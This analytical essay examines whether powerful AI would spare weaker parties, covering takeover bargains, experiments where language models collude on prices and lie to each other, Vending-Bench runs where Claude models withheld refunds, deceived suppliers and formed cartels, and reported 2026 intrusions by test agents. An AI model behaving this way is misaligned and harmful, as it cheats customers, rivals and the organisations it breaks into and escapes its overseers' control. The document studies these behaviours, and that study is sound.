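An AI that could trust its own copies, needed nothing from people and had no rivals would escape most of the losses described so far, but it might still have to worry about meeting something stronger. According to the insurance argument, any agent may one day meet a stronger one, which may treat it the way it treated those weaker than itself. A powerful agent gives up very little by showing restraint, so a prudent one will treat the weak well. Unlike concern for reputation among equals, this worry could restrain an agent that no longer needs anyone's trade or help.

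### A chain of stronger and stronger civilisations

Imagine a long line of civilisations, each of which meets a weaker one and later a stronger one. If the stronger side spares the weaker, each gets a payoff of 2. If it exploits the weaker, it gets 3 and the weaker gets 0. A civilisation in the middle of the line gets 3 from its two meetings if everyone exploits, and 4 if everyone spares.

Proponents of the argument suggest that everyone should treat a weaker civilisation as that civilisation treated those weaker than itself. An exploiter gains 1 at first but loses 2 later if it meets a stronger civilisation that follows this rule, so sparing the weak is the better choice if the chance of such a meeting is above one half. But if everyone else exploits, a civilisation that spares the weak gets only 2 and no later reward. The rule protects the weak only once enough strong civilisations follow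 it, and the argument doesn't explain how that would happen.

The rule also discourages civilisations from punishing exploiters. If a civilisation punishes a known exploiter by exploiting it, the next stronger civilisation will see that the punisher exploited someone weaker, and will exploit the punisher too. The punisher would do better to spare the exploiter, so the threat meant to deter exploitation is not credible. The rule works only if punishing an exploiter doesn't count as exploitation. But then the stronger civilisation has to know what the weaker one did and also what its victim had done before, and so on for each earlier victim.

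### When the insurance is worth its price

Restraint pays if

chance of meeting a stronger agent × chance that it rewards restraint × gain from the reward > cost of restraint.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of meeting a stronger one, and restraint toward the weak means giving up 1% of what it has. If the stronger agent rewards that restraint, the agent saves half of all it has. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of reward, given a meeting, is above 20%. At a 5% chance, the expected gain is 0.25%, which is less than the 1% given up, while at 30% it is 1.5%.

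Restraint helps an agent only as far as it raises the chance of good treatment, and that increase is easy to overestimate. A kind stronger agent might spare an exploiter too, and an indifferent one would rob even an agent that had never harmed anyone. If an agent has a 40% chance of good treatment after sparing the weak and a 30% chance after robbing them, restraint adds only 10 percentage points. In the example, that is worth 0.5%, which is too little to justify restraint.

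The reward may also come late. If the meeting is ten years away and the agent has to give up the benefits of exploitation now, the expected gain of 1.5% is worth only about 0.5% to an agent with an annual discount factor of 0.9. Restraint would be worthwhile only if the discount factor were above about 0.96.

### Being tested in a simulation

The stronger agent might instead be simulating the world that the weaker one lives in. Matolcsi (2024) develops this idea most fully in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

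Matolcsi proposes that if people one day build a well-aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they should spend a small part of their resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be good enough that a young AI couldn't tell them from reality. When a badly aligned AI took over one of these simulated worlds, the people running the simulation would watch what the AI did. If it left the inhabitants alive and free, and changed its own code so that it would never harm them, they would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed the inhabitants, they would stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

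An AI that took over the real Earth would have to consider that it might be in one of these tests. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible, it would lose one planet by sparing people in the real world and gain ten by sparing them in a test. Sparing them is therefore the better choice if the chance of a test is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the AI thinks the testers are only 50% likely to hand over the reward, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%.

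The AI could do better still by waiting to decide until it was intelligent enough to find out whether its world was real. Matolcsi would therefore reward only an AI that committed itself before trying to find out.

Even if this works, people get much less than good treatment, because they keep only Earth while the AI takes the rest of the reachable universe. Matolcsi also accepts that the offer would not stop an AI from killing a great many people during its takeover if this made victory more likely. He would reduce the number of planets offered in proportion to the number of people killed, but losing a few planets would matter little to an AI competing for the universe.

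### Reasoners who choose alike

The meeting and simulation versions require the stronger agent to find out what the weaker one did, but another version does not. In 1985 Douglas Hofstadter argued that if two players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma reason in the same way, they will make the same choice. Each is then choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal, so each should cooperate. He called this superrationality.

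*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how their institute turned the idea into mathematics. Its researchers designed a program called FairBot that reads the other player's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. This is a considerable improvement on Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperated only with exact copies of themselves.

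An agent deciding whether to spare the weak might similarly reason that a stronger agent will think the same way and reach the same decision about it. If their decisions always matched, each civilisation in the chain would be choosing between payoffs of 4 and 3. Otherwise, sparing the weak is worthwhile only if it means that the stronger agent is at least 50 percentage points more likely to do the same.

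Agents in different positions may not all choose to treat weaker agents well. An agent near the top has less to fear from stronger ones, so it might understand the argument and still decide to exploit. Stronger agents might also all settle on a different policy, such as cooperating with anyone who can read their code and exploiting everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this. They think superintelligences could cooperate by inspecting each other's minds, but people couldn't join in because they can't tell which AIs would keep a bargain.

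### Who would pay, and for what

A stronger agent that rewards past restraint gives something up for behavior that has already happened. Proponents can reply that it too may have a superior to fear, but then that superior would also need a reason to reward restraint. The reward makes more sense if the stronger agent cares about the weak and wants others to expect a reward for sparing them. Matolcsi's testers would reward the AI because they don't want people in less fortunate worlds to die. The AI's self-interest therefore leads it to spare people only because the testers care about them.

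The prospect of meeting a kind, stronger agent might still lead an AI to do very little for people. It could kill everyone, keep scans of their brains, and sell the scans if it ever met someone who wanted them. This would probably take fewer resources than leaving people alive on Earth. In the discussion below Matolcsi's essay, Nate Soares says such a sale to aliens seems more likely to him than a rescue by surviving humans elsewhere. Matolcsi would give the AI two planets instead of ten if people survived only as simulated minds, so the AI would have a reason to prefer leaving them alive.

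The stronger agent might also reward something different. Soares sees no particular reason to expect that anyone simulating an AI would reward it for being nice to people. Matolcsi replies that the AI would ask who would bother to simulate Earth at the moment when humans build powerful AI, and that humanity's descendants are an obvious answer. This reply seems fair for a simulation of Earth, but it doesn't help with the case where the AI might meet a stronger alien, because the AI has no similar way to guess what an unknown alien would reward.

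A commenter on the essay raises the harder problem that an AI that had defeated people could run its own simulations and reward AIs in them for taking Earth. If human testers give ten planets for sparing Earth, AI testers give ten for taking it, and both are equally likely, the rewards cancel out and an AI just loses Earth by sparing it. Matolcsi thinks people would offer more than the AI, because many of them would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that valued every planet equally would not give up that much to take it.

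### Which of the weak count

Few people spare insects in case a stronger being is watching. If a stronger agent judges others by how they treat every weaker creature, most people have already failed, and an AI that spared people but poisoned insects might fail too. Sparing more kinds of creature also means giving up more. An agent that expects to gain 1.5% from restraint, and loses 0.1% for each kind of creature it spares, would still benefit from sparing ten kinds but would lose overall by sparing twenty.

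An agent could use fewer resources by sparing only creatures above some threshold of intelligence. Proponents warn that a superior could do the same and set its threshold just above the agent's own intelligence, so the agent is safest setting its own threshold very low. But a superior can draw its line anywhere, whatever the agent did. The agent would have to guess where, and perhaps the most natural line is between creatures that can make agreements and those that can't, which would protect people but not insects.

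Matolcsi considers whether people should behave differently because they too may be living in a simulation. He tentatively concludes that they shouldn't, though he wonders about being especially kind to young AIs. He thinks an AI would have a much clearer idea than people do of what its simulators wanted.

### How cheap restraint is

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the AI's energy by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault won't hand over $77 just because he can easily afford it.

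Yudkowsky is clearly right to reject the claim that AI will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The insurance argument, however, does give the AI a reason to make a sacrifice for Earth, so the argument is stronger if that sacrifice is small. But sunlight may not be the main thing the AI gives up. Leaving Earth habitable could delay its expansion into space, and galaxies are moving out of reach all the time. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million.

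Another commenter points out that people left alive might build a second hostile AI. Even a small chance of this could be far worse for the AI than the lost sunlight or the delay. The table assumes, as before, a 10% chance of a meeting and a gain of half of everything the AI has.

| What sparing people costs the AI | Share of its resources | Chance of reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| The cost in the earlier example | 1% | 20% |
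| A 0.1% risk of losing everything to a new AI | 0.1% | 2% |
| A year's delay, on Matolcsi's upper estimate | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Earth's sunlight | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 110 million |

Even if restraint requires the AI to give up as little as in the last two rows, a small chance of reward justifies it only if the AI has some reason to think that kindness is more likely than cruelty to be rewarded. Nobody can estimate such chances to within one in a million, and a superior that rewards cruelty may be just as likely as one that rewards kindness.

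### Whether anyone could afford to save humanity

Matolcsi wrote his essay in reply to Soares, who had argued that sound reasoning about such deals would not lead a superintelligence to treat people well. Some of Soares's objections apply to schemes other than Matolcsi's. Soares argued that people can't get half the universe from an AI by promising it a smaller reward later, and that a sensible AI would ignore threats because giving in invites more. Matolcsi asks for one planet, offers ten in return, and promises not to punish an AI that refuses.

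Soares's main objection is that the people who would have to pay may be too few. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of success only because they don't know which way a nearly certain outcome will go, so the figure doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches. If humanity is now 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, it succeeds in about one branch in 4 × 10²². Soares thinks the survivors would then struggle to buy a single star for everyone else, even if they offered everything they had.

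Matolcsi answers that the payers could come from branches that split off 200 years ago instead of today, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same plan. Soares agrees that going back 50 years would probably be enough to find branches that succeed, but he thinks more distantly related civilisations would have many more doomed populations to save and less reason to choose ours.

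Some commenters prefer a wider arrangement, similar to an insurance pool, in which every species that builds a well-aligned AI would give planets to the badly aligned AIs of other species in exchange for sparing their makers. If one species in 1,000 succeeds and gives ten planets for each failure, it would give up about 10,000 planets, which is very little for a civilisation that owns many galaxies. Soares expects the premiums to be high, because if one species fails at alignment, others like it probably fail too.

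They also disagree about whether it matters how many simulations the survivors run. Soares says it doesn't, because an AI that cares about the whole universe will consider only the total it can gain. To such an AI, a million simulations that each offer ten planets are worth the same as one that offers ten million planets. Matolcsi agrees about this kind of AI, but he thinks the first AI to take over may instead ask how likely it is to be in a simulation currently. In that case, running a million simulations would persuade it, while running only one would not.

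After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew part of his case. He had argued that simulators couldn't work out which doomed civilisations had really existed, and so would waste their payments on imaginary ones. He conceded that this was wrong, since the simulators could wait for a real species near them to launch a dangerous AI. He also accepted that the share of aliens who would pay because of such an agreement was not vanishingly small. But he still expects people's fate to depend largely on the whims of whichever aliens bought them, and to be strange more often than pleasant.

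Even on Matolcsi's account, the reward has to come from somebody who succeeded at alignment. If badly aligned AIs took over everywhere, nobody would be left to reward them for sparing their makers. As another commenter says, such deals can multiply the benefits of succeeding at alignment but can't replace that success.

### An agent sure that it has no superior

The insurance argument gives no reason for restraint to an agent that is certain nothing stronger exists. This can also undermine the argument for everyone below it. If every civilisation knew its rank, the strongest would exploit the second strongest however well it had behaved. The second strongest would then gain nothing by sparing the third, and so on down the line. The chain store's threats fail by similar reasoning, which starts at the last town and works back to the first.

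Proponents reply that no agent could be certain that no stronger one exists. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, so older and stronger civilisations may exist far away. Matolcsi adds that an AI can't know how much computing power exists outside its own world, so it can't easily rule out that it is in a simulation.

But an agent could give up restraint without being certain that it has no superior. If restraint takes 1% of its resources, and a superior would have a 30% chance of rewarding it with a gain equal to half of them, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a superior is above about 6.7%. An agent that put that chance at 5% would exploit the weak. Its estimate would probably also fall as it spread through space and found nobody. Matolcsi's AI would have bound itself to restraint by then, but an AI that hadn't would have less and less reason for restraint as its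 power grew.

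## How other agents, markets and developers respond to exploitative AI

Nobody knows whether an AI will ever meet a stronger one, but customers, competitors and developers already react to what AI systems do. Some of these reactions take away the gains from exploitation, while others leave them intact or even increase them.

### When a profitable pattern disappears

Trivedi and colleagues call a system's optimisation self-undermining when the change that most improves its score on past data lowers its score in use because people adapt to it. They call the difference between the two scores the "train-test-deploy gap".

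Suppose a system can exploit a pattern with intensity *x*. On past data its profit is 10*x*, but when the system is in use, other people adapt, which reduces that profit by 5*x*².

| Intensity | Profit on past data | Profit in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |

Above an intensity of 1, training keeps pushing the system in the wrong direction. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this always happens when others respond in their own interest, their responses change smoothly with the system's behaviour, and those responses harm the system more than it gains directly.

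But the system in this example does best at an intensity of 1, exploiting the pattern moderately rather than not at all, much as Olson's ruler did best by taking half of the harvest. A developer who measured profit in use could find that level by trial and error.

The requirement that others' responses harm the system also fails when victims adapt by giving in. People slowly submitted to an extortionate program once they knew it was a machine, and the networks that Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort also gave in.

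The argument about exploiting regularities applies well to exploitation of people that depends on their ignorance or habits, such as fraud, but poorly to exploitation that depends on their weakness. For example, workers in a town with only one employer may understand exactly how it underpays them, but that doesn't raise their wages.

### Whether a system could predict the response

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a capable enough system could predict others' adaptations and plan for them. Past data can't show how people will behave around a system that has never existed before. People who know that a system is predicting them may also change their behaviour in response. And there are too many people, institutions and other AI systems to model together, so developers simplify the problem by treating the others as fixed, which is the mistake that prediction was meant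 to avoid.

They add that even perfect prediction would not be enough in an open society, because people expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them, and they disagree about values in ways that no single objective can settle.

The first answer is convincing about predicting everything, but an exploiter only has to adapt faster than its victims, or try several policies and drop the ones that fail. The second answer describes what people ought to accept, and it restrains a system only if they can still overrule that system.

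Trivedi and colleagues think AI deployment often lacks the conditions under which competition produces cooperation. They note that in one experiment where language models cooperated, the models met repeatedly, could identify their partners and played by fixed rules. Even under these conditions, agents may learn to cooperate with each other at somebody else's expense.

### Language models that keep prices high

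Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. After each round, each model received both prices and its own firm's sales. The instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest colluding or punishing a rival's price cuts, or mention that the rival was a computer. The models could communicate only through the prices they set.

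The models quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Prices and profits were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales.

The models kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage, taken from another session, about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. The models' behaviour was also consistent with punishment, in which one firm responded to the other's low price by setting low prices for several rounds before raising them again.

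Suppose two shops buy a product for $1 and sell it for $3, and each earns $100 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it takes all the customers and earns $190 that day. If the other then starts a permanent price war that leaves both with nothing, the cut is worthwhile only for a shop with a daily discount factor below about 0.47. The threat of retaliation protects each shop from being undercut, but it also keeps prices high for customers, who usually can't retaliate individually.

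The customers in this experiment could only respond by buying less. In a real market, new sellers might enter and charge less, or the authorities might intervene. But competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and these models reached high prices without one. An American justice official has warned companies that "the model did it" will not count as compliance.

Fish and colleagues got similar results in auctions, with unequal firms, and with the newer model GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that could sell several products divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also cite research from outside the laboratory showing that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, though such firms may differ in other ways.

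### Lying to other models

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep their word to each other. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. It then saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The researchers used three models (GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6) and repeated each of 126 combinations 20 times.

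Lying varied widely between games. Llama broke its word in 10.2% of cases in a game about overfishing and in 98.6% in one about a crowded bar. In the games with the most broken promises, the models' private plans already included more than 90% of them. But those plans are only text the models produced, and may not show what caused their behaviour.

The clearest exploitation occurred in a game where five diners split a bill equally. If all of them order cheap meals, each gets a payoff of 3, and if all order expensive ones, each gets 2. Switching to an expensive meal always raises a diner's payoff by 3.8 and lowers each other diner's by 1.2.

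| Group | Each majority agent earned | The lone agent earned |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama | 2.99 | – |
| Five GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | – |
| Four GPT-5.2 and one Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Four GPT-5.2 and one Llama | 2.37 | 0.82 |
| Four Claude and one Llama | 2.62 | 0.02 |

Llama tended to order cheap meals when the others announced that they would. GPT-5.2 and Claude announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, so a GPT-5.2 agent earned more in a group with a Llama agent than with only other GPT-5.2 agents. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though the Llama agent could see each time that the others had lied. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

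The five Llama agents earned the most of all. This resembles the result for extortioners, who beat every partner they meet but do badly among themselves. A population of exploiters would have done better if all of them had cooperated, but no single exploiter could have brought that about by ordering cheaply. (The Llama group also broke its word in 98.4% of cases, by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, so a high rate of lying does not always mean exploitation.)

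When GPT-5.2 and Claude faced each other, each lied about 90% of the time in the first round. By the fourth round they had stopped lying, and their ratings of each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. This is a small example of what Trivedi and colleagues predict, since the lies disappeared once they no longer fooled anyone. But each agent kept ordering expensive meals, which raised the others' bills, and still earned 2.

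In the other games, the gaps between models were much smaller, at most 0.45. Shi and colleagues warn against treating their figures as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive. Victims in their experiment also could not leave the game or get outside help.

### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives them a longer task in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It buys stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible. A model's score is its average over five runs.

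On Vending-Bench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. Claude made some of its money by cheating. Claude World, a fan site, reports that the model withheld refunds from customers and later listed this among its successes, estimating that it had saved hundreds of dollars. It also won a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to buy from nobody else. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version where several models compete, it organised its three rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

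This shows that cheating can bring in money, but not that it explains the whole lead of about $2,500. Comparing later models doesn't settle the question either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model dropped most of its predecessors' bad behaviour and earned less. It still fixed prices, though less often. But on its highest setting it also wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. It also did poorly on an unrelated test. Its lower earnings may therefore be due to forgetting more rather than being more honest.

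The dishonest tactics returned in the next model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from elsewhere, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

In July 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5 in the Arena against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, an openly available model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six runs. At one point it recognised that price-fixing might break American law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

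Opus 5 did not win, however. The Japanese site TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 had broken an agreement with Kimi K3 and hid this for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports an earlier case in which the more honest agent also won, with GPT-5.5 beating Opus 4.7 without such tactics. Its source is Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

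Agents in these simulations could therefore earn very large sums with or without exploiting others. The design may also have made cheating unusually attractive, because the score counts only money at the end of one year, so an agent that ruined its reputation near the end of the year wouldn't lower its score. A model that recognised the business as a simulation might also behave differently in a real one, though nobody has established that models reliably tell the two apart.

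### Whether competition selects for selfish AI

Even if cheating helps only some agents, businesses might keep choosing those agents. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will therefore favour selfish AI systems. He argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they differ from one another, developers base new ones on those that did well, and the most successful ones spread. He expects companies and armies that refuse to use the most effective systems to lose to rivals that use them, and he expects those systems to include ones that deceive people and gain power over them.

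He uses "selfish" to mean having traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which summarises the argument, counts a system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves many people without jobs, even if it has no idea what a person is. This definition is much broader than exploitation and includes harm caused by indifference. An argument that selection favours selfish AI in this sense does not by itself show that selection favours AI that exploits people.

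Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms through which evolution has produced cooperation would protect people. Animals return favours, but people may have little to offer AI systems that work far better and faster than they do. Animals also help their relatives, but the same tendency would lead AI systems to help other AI systems. Cooperative groups can outcompete other groups, but groups made up only of AI systems might outcompete groups that include people.

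Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that developers' choices are more like breeding than natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) relies on their argument. Wild animals had to compete for food and territory, so they evolved a drive to take resources and keep them from others. People select AI systems for usefulness, which should make the systems submissive. If anything, the systems become sycophantic and agree with users they should contradict.

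People have bred wolves into dogs that obey them. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009), a commentary on a dispute about Darwin, points out that breeding is a special case of natural selection, in which the breeder is part of the animal's environment. A breeder who selects for one trait also gets whatever traits come with it. Similarly, an AI's behaviour depends on which behaviour developers and their customers reward, and on what else comes with that behaviour.

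A business that chose an agent by its vending score in February 2026 would have picked Opus 4.6 over Gemini 3 Pro. It would also have got an agent that lied to suppliers, and it might have welcomed the lies. People have bred dogs to guard and fight as well as to be friendly. The breeding argument therefore gives some reason to expect that an AI will not exploit its owner, but much less reason to expect that it will not exploit other people for its owner.

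Developers, like breeders, can remove a bad trait only if they notice it, so whether misaligned variants spread depends partly on how well developers can detect them. Mohseni has derived a formal condition for this.

### Prices as a restraint

An AI agent might also exploit the firm that runs it by diverting the firm's computers to other uses. Pinter (2026) models this problem in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Each firm gives its AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, which the agent can use for the firm's work or for an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the underlying problems. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

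Price changes somewhat limit how much AI capacity agents divert. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI work for employees to build on, so they want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work is then more profitable, because it is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. Since the agents care about profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. This restraint comes partly at the expense of employees, through lower wages.

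The second part of the model weakens this restraint. The more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely it is that a common disaster will destroy part of every firm's income. An agent diverts capacity up to the point where

share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit from one more unit of useful work = score from one more diverted unit.

A disaster reduces the firm's income but not the agent's score. An agent that expects others to divert a lot also expects the firm to keep less of its profit, so it has less reason to do useful work. No single agent affects the risk of disaster enough for that risk to make it divert less.

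Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, in which a disaster would destroy 99% of output. The last two columns follow from his formulas.

| Equilibrium | Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Expected output, as a share of output with no diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 14% | 86% |
| Middle | 35% | 83% | 16% |
| High | 87% | 99% | 1.5% |

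The agents have the same goals in all three equilibria. In the high equilibrium, each diverts most of its capacity because it expects the others to do the same. If the agents' actions did not affect the chance of disaster, only one equilibrium would be possible.

To find out which outcome is more plausible, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to suggest parameter values for the model. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert 1.0–6.6% of capacity and the annual chance of disaster is 0.1–1.3%. These figures are based on guesses, not measurements of how AI agents behave. The low level of diversion also largely follows from the language models' own estimate of how much agents would divert without the shared risk. Two of the 36 scenarios they proposed implied a chance of disaster of about 68% and 83%.

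The model is more useful for showing why markets restrain these agents. Prices restrain them only because they care about their firms' profits, and an agent that cared only about its score would divert everything. A single AI provider that controlled the agents of many firms would have a stake in avoiding the disaster, similar to Olson's encompassing interest. But it would also know that diverting more capacity would lower the wages its firms paid, so putting one provider in control could increase or reduce diversion.

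In Pinter's model, people are better off if owners shift a little spending from computing capacity to checking their agents. Each owner has too little reason to do this alone, because other firms share the benefit of the lower risk.

### What happened after the intrusions of 2026

Pinter's example of AI agents harming other firms really happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That is close to the unauthorised task in Pinter's model, and the harm fell on another company.

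Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These intrusions test how quickly and severely people impose sanctions when AI agents take things without permission.

The first difficulty was identifying who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, though they dated back to April.

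The developers then stopped some of their own work:

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, after a new incident on 20 September | Until it was confident of its safeguards |
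| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported on the broader pause. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

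These measures were substantial, and developers can switch an AI off, a power nobody had over slaveholders or warlords. But the August pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, and had another incident within three weeks. The later pause was much broader, which suggests that OpenAI no longer thought its first response had been enough.

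Governments did less, and none of the steps below stopped a training run or a release. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating AI companies, but it had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and companies would police themselves under it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

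The organisations that the agents broke into had done nothing to cause the intrusions but had to deal with them. OpenAI lost time and a product launch, and customers had to wait for that product. There is little sign that customers left OpenAI over the incidents. Axios, relying on unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), put its yearly revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, up from a reported $40 billion or more in mid-August. Those figures are uncertain, and revenue might have grown even faster without the incidents.

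A developer that stops its work also gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause. Ten days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances. Altman agreed, and both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Without such coordination, the developer that reacts most strongly to its agents' misconduct may lose the most business.

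It is also unclear whether the agents lost anything. A pause harms an AI system by its own standards only if the system has goals that the delay frustrates, and nobody has shown that these agents had such goals. Their behaviour will change mainly through retraining, which selects for certain behaviour rather than deterring the agents with a threat. If developers penalise only the intrusions they detect, training could favour systems that stop breaking in or systems that are better at avoiding detection.

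## When the stronger party no longer needs the weaker

Developers can retrain an AI or switch it off, which gives them some control over how it treats people. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry*, Hume considers a case where the weaker side has no such control. He imagines a species that lives among people and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it can never resist them or make them feel its resentment.

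Hume thinks people would have a duty of humanity to be gentle with creatures that couldn't cause them any trouble, but no duty of justice towards them. The creatures could not own anything, because they would have to hand over whatever people wanted. In his view, rules of justice and property exist because they are useful to society, and people would gain nothing by following those rules with such creatures. Only people's "compassion and kindness" would protect them.

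He says that people are plainly in this position with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority tempted them to think they were in the same position with regard to Native Americans, and to abandon all restraints of justice and even of humanity. They were wrong, since Native nations could and did fight back, but the belief still did great harm. He also says that men in many countries had denied women any property, though women could usually break up the men's alliance against them.

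Hume's creatures can't hurt anyone, but they may still be useful, since they obey orders. Anyone who profits from their work has a reason to feed them, just as Olson's ruler has a reason to leave his subjects enough to keep working. A party that can neither hurt the stronger side nor supply anything it wants lacks even that protection.

### Partners that became dispensable

Beans and other legumes house bacteria in small swellings on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. In a 2003 study, Toby Kiers and colleagues stopped the bacteria on soybean roots from supplying nitrogen by replacing the nitrogen around them with argon. The bacteria reproduced about half as much, apparently because the plant cut their oxygen supply. Mohseni cites this experiment in arguing that a partner can enforce cooperation only if it can withhold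 something the other needs.

Some organisms have lost a partner altogether. Mitochondria, which supply energy to most complex cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* has no mitochondria. Anna Karnkowska and colleagues concluded in 2016 that its ancestors lost them after acquiring another way to do the work that still required them. Most other species with complex cells still have mitochondria, but the host cell largely controls them because most of their genes have moved to its nucleus.

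The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them, even though horses could pull as well as before. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith explains that horses needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and that the land and the labor had become more valuable in other uses. He says feed was not the main problem because food was getting cheaper.

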